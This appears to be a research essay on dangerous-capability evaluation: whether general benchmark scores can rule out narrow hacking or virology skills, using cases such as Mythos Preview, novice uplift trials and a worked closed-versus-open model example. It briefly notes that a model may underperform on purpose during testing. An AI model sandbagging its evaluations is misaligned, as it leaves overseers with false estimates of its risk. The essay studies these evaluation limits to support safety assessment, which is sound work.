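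This is the clearest evidence that adding data can raise a narrow skill without raising a broad one. The skill returned more readily than in O'Brien's attempt, perhaps because the amount of added data was about eight times larger relative to the original training, or because predicting a sequence is easier to relearn than answering questions about biology. The evidence is still limited. The added data only restored the models to the level of an ordinary unfiltered model. Much of the original loss was in a single family, the retroviruses, and the largest model's mutation predictions hardly changed for influenza's family. There was only one training run for each combination of model size and filter, and no one yet knows how to convert these scores into a risk of harm.

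Compute thresholds would not identify such models. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest one took about 6 × 10^21 operations to train, less than a thousandth of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

### Does serious harm require broad competence?

Defenders of general tests can reply that a narrow skill is not enough to cause a catastrophe. A biological attack or a major cyberattack is a long project, and a model skilled in virology and little else could help with only part of it, so a low general score might still be reassuring.

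The hacking half of the gpt-oss study supports this. Most of the model's failures had little to do with hacking. It misjudged time limits, struggled with its tools, made too little use of hints and gave up too soon on promising approaches. It had already been trained extensively to work as an agent, and training on hacking puzzles did not fix those problems. Two other OpenAI models are also consistent with this. GPT-5.6-Cyber was still below "Critical" after specialised training, while in the same month OpenAI could not rule out that level for Astra, a general model.

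But the broad competence can come from the user or a second model. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) tested general language models on designing mutations, with and without biological design tools. Their pooled score for biosecurity risk rose from 0.359 to 0.475 when they could use the tools over several rounds. Claude Fable 5 gained 0.47, and models that started lower tended to gain more. The language model did the planning, using the design tool for the biology, so testing either alone would usually have understated what they could do together. The tools did not help every model, and they helped much less when they measured the wrong property.

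That test shows that a weak general score is a poor reason to judge a design tool safe, because its users can get general ability elsewhere. The language models in the test were good at planning, so it does not show that two weak systems can be combined into a dangerous one.

The objection is more useful as a claim about the minimum general ability, m, that a model needs before it can provide a particular kind of dangerous help. Scoring below a cut-off, c, rules out that help only if c is no higher than m. If c is higher, models that score between m and c have enough general ability to become dangerous, and specialised training could supply the missing skill. Microsoft screens models for "frontier capabilities", but m may be below that level.

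The minimum must also differ between kinds of help. It is probably high for a model that breaks into networks by itself, as the failures of gpt-oss suggest, but could be much lower for one that answers a trained biologist's question about one step. O'Brien's filtered models got more than half of the general-knowledge questions wrong, yet they could answer specialised biology questions from a supplied summary. The team had designed those questions to be easy with the summary, so this is only weak evidence that m can be low.

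To measure m, researchers could give the same specialised training to models with a wide range of general scores and find the lowest general score at which a model becomes good at a harmless stand-in for the dangerous skill. They would have to repeat this with better data, better tools and more skilled users, because each could lower m.

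## Did general measures anticipate the 2026 jump in hacking ability?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at hacking. Largely for that reason, the company did not release it publicly and gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, through a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find unknown flaws in real software with little human help, and could often turn them into working attacks.

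Several groups then estimated how far ahead of the trend the model was, some in hacking and some in general ability. If general scores track hacking skill closely, the two sets of estimates should be about the same.

### An index made only of hacking tests

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a single score, the Cyber-ECI, using a method adapted from Epoch AI's general index. Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, which means using a flaw to make software do something its owner has forbidden. Some are puzzles in which the model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Others use simulated company networks or real flaws that developers have since fixed. Only one tests defence.

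The researchers had to make some adjustments, such as treating 65% as a perfect score on ExploitGym, because its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of its 898 real flaws can be exploited in the way the test demands. Many of the results came from the AI companies themselves. Some benchmarks gave a model one attempt at each task, while others gave it eight or more.

Since early 2025, scores on this index had risen roughly in a straight line. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released two weeks later, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

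Much of the lead came from a few difficult tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of the ExploitGym tasks, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran both models on ExploitGym and helped design it. The results on the simulated networks are more independent, because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built the networks and ran the tests.

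### Why early comparisons disagreed

By contrast, *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, had pooled the hacking results that were public at the time and estimated that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead of the trend, slightly less than GPT-5.5. The upper end of its range was 2.6 months.

One reason for the disagreement is that some testers had used an earlier version of the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed a second simulation, called Cooling Tower. AISI later received a newer version, which completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* GPT-5.5 completed the first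 simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, so it was about level with the early version of Mythos Preview.

The other reason is that many of the tests were too easy. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 35 puzzles from a benchmark called Cybench, and it solved all of them on every attempt, so the benchmark couldn't measure the size of its lead.

The two analyses also disagree about how to interpret the results on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treats this as the strongest evidence against a large jump, because both models seemed to have room to improve. Epoch AI's researchers suspect that they had very little. About 5% of the task descriptions are too vague, and the instructions don't make clear that the model must use one particular flaw, so a capable model may crash the program in another way and get no credit.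 The later results support Epoch AI's interpretation, since harder tests did separate the two models.

Direct tests of a dangerous skill can also understate it. In May, the available hacking tests showed a smaller lead for Mythos Preview than its general scores did.

### The same model on general indices

Anthropic calculates its own version of the general index, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It fitted one straight line to its earlier models and another to its latest ones. The second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on where Anthropic divided the two groups. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that the increase in slope put Mythos five to seven months ahead of Anthropic's previous trend.

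However, that trend includes only Anthropic's models. On the public index, the trend follows the best models from any company, and Claude Opus 4.6 had been about two points below it, so some of the jump was Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

Epoch AI lists no public score for Mythos Preview, so *How good is Mythos?* estimated one from Epoch AI's published code and the results in the system card. The estimate was 160.4, about one month ahead of the trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Adding some benchmarks that the post describes as better raised the lead to two months, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5 months. The closest model with an official score is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. It scored 162.5, about two weeks of progress above the trend value of 162.0 for that date.

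| Measure | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests, Epoch AI (June) | 7 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| Hacking tests, *How good is Mythos?* (May) | 0.75 months ahead | 1.4 months ahead |
| Public general index | 1 to 2 months ahead (estimated) | About 1 month behind |
| Anthropic's general index | 5 to 7 months ahead | No figure |

The public index also understated GPT-5.5's hacking ability. This comparison is slightly unfair to the index, because the trend line is based on the strongest version of each model, and GPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version, was above the line.

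Mythos Preview's general scores were high enough that any screen for leading general performance would have picked it out for closer examination. Anthropic saw signs of very strong general ability during training and, for the first time, held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use an early version widely. But someone who knew only the model's public general score would have expected its hacking ability to be a month or two ahead of schedule, and the best estimate is seven months. The uncertainty ranges for these two figures overlap between about 3 and 4.5 months, so the true gap may be much smaller.

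Anthropic's index came closer to the actual size of the jump. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that it is better to compare Claude models with one another. Earlier Claude models consistently scored below their rivals on the public index, and he expects Mythos Preview to share the weaknesses responsible. If it stopped trailing anyway, that was a real break from the trend. The argument is reasonable, but only Anthropic can do the full calculation, because most of the benchmarks are private. The error bars are also wide, because few of those benchmarks were hard enough to measure this model precisely.

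Neither index could have shown which dangerous skill had improved. For the production of known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic judged the model more capable than its predecessors but "effectively similar" for its overall risk assessment. The same gain in general ability came with a big change in hacking ability and a much smaller change in this field.

### Small gains and completed attacks

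A modest gain in ability can produce a large jump in completed attacks. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who points out that steady progress looks sudden on a test that counts only successes above some level of difficulty. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete about 1% of its attacks, while one that succeeds 95% of the time will complete about 36%.

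AISI's results show a milder version of this. On average, Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps of the 32-step simulation and the early version of Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview finished the attack three times. Opus 4.6 never finished it, though it reached step 28 once.

This effect can't account for the whole seven-month lead, because Epoch AI's method estimates how steeply scores on each test rise with ability, which should correct for at least part of it. But the effect does make general scores harder to use in a safety decision. An attacker usually gains much more from a completed attack than from two-thirds of one, and a general index doesn't show how close a model is to completing one.

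### Forecasts based on hacking tests

Measures specific to hacking also fell short. AISI estimates how long each of a set of narrower hacking tasks would take a human expert, then works out the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends.

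AISI can't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. It did this even with a limit on how much text it could process, which AISI applied to every model to keep the results comparable with older ones. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the calculation no longer works.

Before the jump, hacking and general software skills had been advancing at similar rates. AISI calculates that METR's measure of software engineering, which covers a broader set of skills, had been doubling every 4.2 months. A forecaster using either trend in March 2026 would have expected a model weaker at hacking than the one that appeared in April. Hard hacking tests better showed the size of the jump once the model existed, but they had not predicted it.

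The newer version of Mythos Preview also shows that policies requiring new tests only when a developer releases a new model can miss large improvements. It kept the same name, but its results were much better than the earlier version's. AISI warns that later versions of an existing model can meaningfully change estimates of what AI can do.

AISI has since built a harder simulation with no planted flaw. Two models have already solved it, according to KBY Technologies' report *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (1 December 2026).

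### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The evidence for a jump is strong for exploiting flaws and much weaker for finding them. ExploitBench, a test based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google Chrome, shows how different the two skills are. Every model could trigger the flaws it was shown. Mythos Preview gained full control of the program in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so in the standard set-up.

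Researchers have no good unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch AI looked at how many serious flaws 21 large organisations disclosed. The number was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above in May. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the June figure at around 1,500, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos.

But the organisations were also searching much harder than before. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Project Glasswing, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than those tools had. The model does seem better than earlier ones at judging which flaws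 are real and serious, which saves human reviewers a lot of time.

Even a hacking index can mislead readers who treat hacking as one skill. The Cyber-ECI mostly measures exploitation, so its seven-month figure is weak evidence of how well Mythos Preview finds flaws.

### The start-up AISLE's test of small models

In its announcement, Anthropic described several flaws that Mythos Preview had found. AISLE, a start-up with its own AI system for finding flaws, gave some of these to much smaller and cheaper models. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models tested recognised the most prominent one, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. If weak models could really do what Mythos Preview did, general scores would be a very poor guide to hacking skill.

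However, AISLE gave the models a lot of help. It showed them the faulty section of code on its own, explained what the code did, and asked them to check it for vulnerabilities. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints. Mythos Preview had found the flaw by itself in a very large body of code, which is much harder than finding it in an isolated section.

A model that labelled all code vulnerable would also have scored eight out of eight. After a reader raised this problem, AISLE tested six of the models three times each on both the original code and the corrected version. They found the flaw in the original every time, but labelled the corrected code safe in only 6 of 18 attempts. Only gpt-oss-120b did so all three times.

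The experiments show that small models can do much of the analysis once someone has located the right code. Fort states that they do not show that open models can find and exploit such a flaw on their own. He argues that a well-designed system can locate the code, and AISLE has found many real flaws with such systems, using a range of models. AISLE has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

The models' results differed on a harder flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system. Only gpt-oss-120b worked out the full problem, although its general index (141) is lower than those of Gemma 4 31B (142) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (145), which both missed important parts. General scores did not predict which of these models would succeed, but each had only one attempt at a single problem, so the result could easily be chance.

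### Evidence from weaker models

The case of Mythos Preview tests calibration, meaning how accurately general scores indicate how skilled a model is. It can't show whether a low general score rules out hacking skill, because the model's general score wasn't low. To test exclusion, researchers would need to take models that score low on general measures and try to find out whether any of them are good at hacking.

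AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two models anyone can download performed like the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has a general index of 152, between Claude Opus 4.5 (150) and Claude Opus 4.6 (155). It matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks and Opus 4.5 on the 32-step simulation. DeepSeek V4-Pro (149) matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (147) on the simulation.

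General scores would have predicted these results fairly well, and the largest error would have been overestimating DeepSeek's model. This is mildly reassuring about models with broad training. But AISI did not try hard to improve the models' performance. It also chose them because they seemed likely to be the best open models at hacking, and did not search for a weak general model with an unexpected talent. Neither model was deliberately trained as a specialist.

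Attackers are already using models below the frontier. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency explained that attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to other models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

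This shows that a model can be useful to an attacker without being among the best of its day. A screen limited to frontier models, like Microsoft's, could miss some of the models that attackers now use. Ready-made hacking software may also reduce the general ability a model needs.

But the report doesn't show that models with low general scores have high hacking skill. The NCSC says that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. The harm came from attackers doing familiar things more cheaply and more often. Some attackers may also have used frontier models through the illegal resellers, and the published account does not separate their attacks from the rest.

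Cheap models are also not necessarily weak. GLM-5.2 scores higher on the general index than GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025. Even gpt-oss-20b, one of the smallest models in AISLE's test, scores 137, well above the best models of early 2024, which score about 127. METR's template suggests setting general cutoffs below the level of those 2024 models, so all of the models in AISLE's test would probably have needed further testing under it. They are counterexamples to a cutoff at the frontier, but they are not evidence against a cutoff as low as METR's template suggests.

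## Which tests could support a claim that a skill is absent?

A developer does not need a correlation to rule out a dangerous skill if the skill depends on some simpler ability that the model lacks. The argument runs:

1. Anything with the dangerous skill can do task C.
2. The model cannot do C, however hard people try to make it succeed.
3. Therefore the model lacks the dangerous skill.

A model that cannot write a working program in any language cannot write a working attack on a web browser, because the attack requires a working program. This conclusion is certain if the model cannot write a program and the attack requires one, so the tests have to establish both.

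METR's template has a criterion for each premise. First, the task should "seem prerequisite", meaning that an AI that cannot do it very likely lacks the skill. Second, the model must robustly fail the task, even after fine-tuning and anything else an attacker with a full copy of the model might try.

"Very likely" and "robustly" both leave room for error, and the errors add up. Suppose that 1% of models that truly cannot do C have the dangerous skill anyway. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that this model can do C and the testers failed to bring it out. If we assume the worst, that a model with the hidden ability always has the dangerous skill too, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

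0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 6%

A perfect choice of task would lower this only to 5%, while cutting the chance of an elicitation failure to 1% would lower it to about 2%.

The difficulty of the task matters too. A model with the dangerous skill can be expected to pass an easy task, so failing one is evidence that the skill is absent. But most models will pass, and the argument doesn't apply to them. More models fail a hard task, but a dangerous model might fail it as well. The argument therefore works best for weak models, which can fail even easy tasks.

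### Bottlenecks

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a related method called a bottleneck assessment. Testers check whether the model helps people past a bottleneck, a step that stops most would-be attackers, like those in Microsoft's screen. For instance, if laboratory technique stops novices from making biological weapons, they test whether the model enables novices to carry out laboratory protocols. If novices using the model still perform well below expert level, the developer can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains.

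METR's prerequisite is something the model must be able to do, whereas a bottleneck is something a particular attacker can't do. A trained technician has the laboratory technique that a novice lacks, but may be stuck on choosing a design. A model that can't teach laboratory technique might still help the technician. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that experts can pick the wrong bottleneck, and gives the example of a model that fails at inventing new biological threats but contributes in a way nobody tested.

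### When something else supplies the missing ability

The first premise can hold for a whole project without holding for the model, because the model may be able to use a tool for the part it does badly. Designing an experiment may require arithmetic, for example, but a model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model might fail an assessment with today's tools but pass it with later ones.

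A document can fill a gap in knowledge. O'Brien's filtered models, for example, could answer specialised biology questions when given a summary. A human partner can supply planning, judgement or skilled hands. A second model can also fill gaps. The Frontier Model Forum describes one model that is good at generating ideas but poor at working out the details, and another with the opposite strengths. Each would fail a bottleneck assessment alone, but an attacker could use both.

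A model may also learn the missing ability from examples in its prompt. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that this makes failures by a small margin hard to interpret. A model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task looks safe from its test results, but a few good examples might enable it to pass them all.

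Testers can deal with much of this by testing a certain kind of user together with the model, a given set of tools and the published literature. The second premise then becomes a claim that this combination can't do C. That claim is harder to establish and goes out of date faster, but it is closer to what a developer needs to know.

A test is also more useful if it measures an ability that is hard to get elsewhere. Working out why a particular cell culture keeps dying is a better choice than recalling facts or doing arithmetic, which anyone can do with a search engine or a calculator. Without the model, an attacker would need an experienced virologist to solve that problem, and an attacker who already has one gains less from the model.

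### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A success shows that a model can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart deny that failures can show the most a model can do, and their main example is the hacking benchmark CyberSecEval 2. In the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, which are common flaws in which a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, which is software that organises a model's work and connects it to tools. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. An evaluator who saw only the first result could have concluded that the skill was absent.

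This example also casts some doubt on the weak correlation that Ren and colleagues found between general scores and scores on the exploitation tests in the same benchmark. If testers brought out so little of each model's ability, the scores may have depended more on the test set-up than on the models.

One reply is that a developer needs only a limited upper bound. Let s(E) be the highest success rate that people can get from the model with effort E, where effort includes skill, time, tools and training data. If the testers use effort T, they observe s(T). That is a lower bound on what the model could do with unlimited effort. But extra effort should not make the best result worse, so it is also an upper bound on what less well-equipped people can achieve:

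s(E) ≤ s(T) whenever E ≤ T

Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle for misuse by humans, but only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Developers can test versions of the model that never refuse and can fine-tune it, which users of a closed model may be unable to do. They lose these advantages if they publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or if someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations very probably miss important threats or fail to bring out everything the model can do.

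The inequality also treats effort as a single quantity, although skill and the number of attempts both matter. Ten experts may be more skilled than any one user and still miss a prompt that one of a million users finds by luck. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends leaving room for improved techniques and treating results as valid for a limited time.

Prerequisite tasks make the testers' job easier because testers need to show only that the model can't do a simple part of a dangerous skill, rather than draw out the whole skill at its best. They can train the model intensively on that part with plentiful harmless examples, without assembling hazardous data. If the model still fails badly, a cleverer prompt is unlikely to make it succeed. Such training may also expose a model that is underperforming on purpose, if the testers have correct answers to train it on.

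The reply is most convincing for weak models. According to Barnett and Thiergart, a sophisticated attacker may find it easier to do the work directly than to spend heavily on getting good results from a model no better than people. They make an exception for a model that could automate attacks on a large scale.

### Which general benchmarks measure a prerequisite?

One simple check is whether a human expert in the dangerous field could fail the benchmark. Many good virologists could not solve a competition mathematics problem, so virology does not require that ability, even if the two correlate strongly across models. The abilities required also depend on the task the model would perform. The table gives plausible judgements for two cases.

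| General ability | Answering a biologist's questions | Breaking into a network alone |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding ordinary written language | Required | Required |
| Competition mathematics | Not required | Not required |
| Writing working programs | Not required | Required |
| Carrying out a long series of steps | The biologist can do this | Required |

Almost every current language model can understand ordinary text, so testing for that ability would rule out hardly any of them. Difficult benchmarks, such as competition mathematics, do separate models, but they mostly measure abilities that dangerous skills don't require. A coding benchmark comes closest to doing both jobs, separating models and measuring a required ability, but only for hacking. Even then the cutoff must be low, because an attack might need competent programming without needing the ability to solve the benchmark's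 hardest problems.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends general benchmarks for a different purpose, comparing a new model with one that developers have already assessed, as Google DeepMind did with Flash-Lite. But it warns that a model that gains a new way to help in a laboratory, such as interpreting images, may need thorough testing even if its general scores are below the frontier.

A test of an ability that is only correlated with a dangerous skill may also give no warning before the skill appears. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if a third factor produces both abilities, they can appear together. A true prerequisite cannot appear after the skill that depends on it, but it could appear at the same time, or so shortly before that both appear between two rounds of testing.

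### The Virology Capabilities Test

Few general benchmarks measure a prerequisite for a dangerous skill, so the obvious alternative is to test the dangerous field itself. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, is the best-known written test of practical virology. Its questions describe a laboratory problem, often with a photograph, and ask what would explain or fix it. The writers aimed for questions whose answers nobody could find online. Epoch AI reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

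That figure is low partly because of the scoring. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes questions with 4 to 10 statements each, from which a person must pick out every true one. Someone who flipped a coin for each statement would get about 6% of four-statement questions right and about 0.1% of ten-statement questions.

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts on questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Companies could use biology benchmarks to help rule out risk while models scored below experts. Once models passed the experts, the results could no longer help rule out risk, but they didn't show that the models were dangerous either. Epoch AI considers a low score a good sign that a model adds little risk, and a high score ambiguous.

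Zhang and colleagues tested whether beginners could use this ability. Ten people without a science background worked through written biology tests, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically each did one longer task, either with or without AI. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Across all tasks, AI raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

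On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which put them above the experts. AI models working alone often scored higher still, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. The only one of the eight test sets to show no benefit was a long virology design task, on which people scored 58% without AI and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key published paper for this task, which probably supplied most of what the AI would have added. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

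### Novices in a laboratory

Written tests can't show whether someone can keep cells alive. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

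The participants had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. These model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues gave each task as a goal, with no protocol, and the participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

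The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so, compared with five of the 76 without it. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. A gap that large in AI's favour would arise about 6% of the time if AI made no difference.

Both studies used models from about the same time, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so their results make a useful comparison:

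| Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (written) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (written) | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Growing cells (laboratory) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core tasks (laboratory) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the participants were different and half of those in the laboratory were studying biology-related subjects. But AI multiplied the novices' written scores by four or five and had a much smaller effect in the laboratory.

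Hong and colleagues suggest some explanations. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video conveys manual technique better than text. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though models can interpret photographs of failed experiments. This suggests that users did not get the most out of the models, and METR notes that such trials may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools.

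The laboratory result does not prove that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

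The models helped novices less than their written test scores suggested, which is reassuring for a claim of absence. If a model that beats virologists on written tests gives novices only modest help in the laboratory, one that does badly on those tests will probably give them less. But this might not hold for every kind of help. The clearest gain in the laboratory was in growing cells, for which the models could give ordinary step-by-step instructions. A model might fail every expert-level virology question and still explain that procedure well. A developer therefore needs to test a model on easy questions as well as hard ones before concluding that it is no use to a novice.

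The trial also covered only novices, and its models were well over a year old by December 2026. METR proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether developers are still interpreting benchmarks correctly. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR gives for the written test set LAB-Bench, but it took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Even a large effect would need interpreting. Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute predicted that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high.

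### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, before the laboratory trial began, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that it had not determined that the model could do this but "could not rule out the need" for stronger safeguards. Anthropic therefore released the model with extra filters on dangerous biology and tighter security against theft.

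Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a written exercise that provided part of the evidence. Participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or a version of Claude without safeguards, and biodefence experts graded the plans. According to *Primers • Claude 4*, a set of online technical notes, the average score was 25% without AI and 63% with Opus 4, or about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had set the highest acceptable ratio at 2.8.

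Opus 4 was therefore below the limit, but Anthropic did not treat this as evidence that the skill was absent. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic had to apply the stronger safeguards unless it could show that a model was "sufficiently far below" the danger threshold. It applied them to Opus 4 but not to Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model from the same release that raised scores by a factor of only 1.7. Both models were below the limit of 2.8, so the decision depended on how far below it each one was.

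Outsiders can't judge whether the limit was set at the right level. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic did not publish its grading scheme. Anthropic associated a fivefold increase with significant additional risk, but a starting score of 25% would have to rise to 125% to meet that threshold.

Anthropic also ran a laboratory study in 2024 and found no sign that Claude helped. But the study had only eight participants and used basic protocols, and the group without AI did surprisingly well, so Claude had little room to improve the results.

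### Two models with the same low score

Suppose two models each score 120 on a general index, below the best models of early 2024, and a developer wants to know whether either could help a novice with virology. The first is closed. Users can reach it only through the developer's servers, and complete records show that it was trained on an ordinary mix of text. The second is openly released, and another company downloaded it, trained it further on a large collection of virology papers and published the result. The numbers in the table are invented, except for the expert average mentioned below.

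| Evidence | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| General index | 120 | 120 |
| Prerequisite tasks solved | 0 of 300 | 40 of 300 |
| Virology test, as released | 3% | 9% |
| Virology test, after trial fine-tuning | 5% | 21% |

The two models have identical general scores, so these scores can't distinguish them, although the low score is more reassuring for the closed model because its training was ordinary.

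**Prerequisite tasks.** The testers write 300 harmless troubleshooting problems that any useful virology adviser should be able to solve, such as working out why a common cell culture died. Both models get web search, relevant papers and a skilled partner who asks good questions. The closed model fails every problem, so its success rate on similar problems is probably no higher than about 1%. The open model solves 40, so it does not lack the prerequisite ability, and these results can't support a claim that it lacks the dangerous skill.

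On a domain test like SecureBio's, experts average about 22%, and the developer sets its limit at half of that, 11%. Both models score below the limit as released, so a developer that ran only this test would pass both.

**Training-data records.** No set of tests covers every part of virology. The closed model's records help fill this gap by showing that nobody trained it on an unusual speciality that the tests missed. The open model's records show that it did have such training, and testers can use them to decide which topics to examine more closely.

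In **trial fine-tuning**, the testers train each model further on virology questions. The closed model reaches 5%, about what novices with only the internet scored in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so it seems to have had little hidden knowledge. The open model rises from 9% to 21%, almost the expert average. Its earlier score reflected poor elicitation, and anyone who downloads the model can repeat the training.

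After fine-tuning, the closed model is six percentage points below the limit. Its safety margin is somewhat larger in practice because its users can't fine-tune it. The open model is ten points above the limit, and someone with better data than the testers might push it higher.

**Expiry date.** METR's template calls for repeating its full evaluations at least every six months, and the closed model's developer could do the same. The claim would lapse sooner if the developer trained the model further, connected it to new laboratory tools or lost control of its weights. If somebody found a better way to bring out the model's skill, the developer could add safeguards or withdraw the model.

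The developer could then claim that, for the next six months, novices who use the closed model through the company's servers are unlikely to get expert-level help with virology. The claim would not cover hacking or chemical weapons, which need their own tests. It would cover simple laboratory instructions only if the developer had tested those too.

The open model fails on the evidence in the table. Even if it had reached only 5% after fine-tuning, its developer would still be in a weaker position, because nobody can recall the copies. METR makes the same exception to its proposal for twice-yearly trials, which assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. For a model that anyone can download, the margin would have to allow for all the data and tools that people might add in later years.
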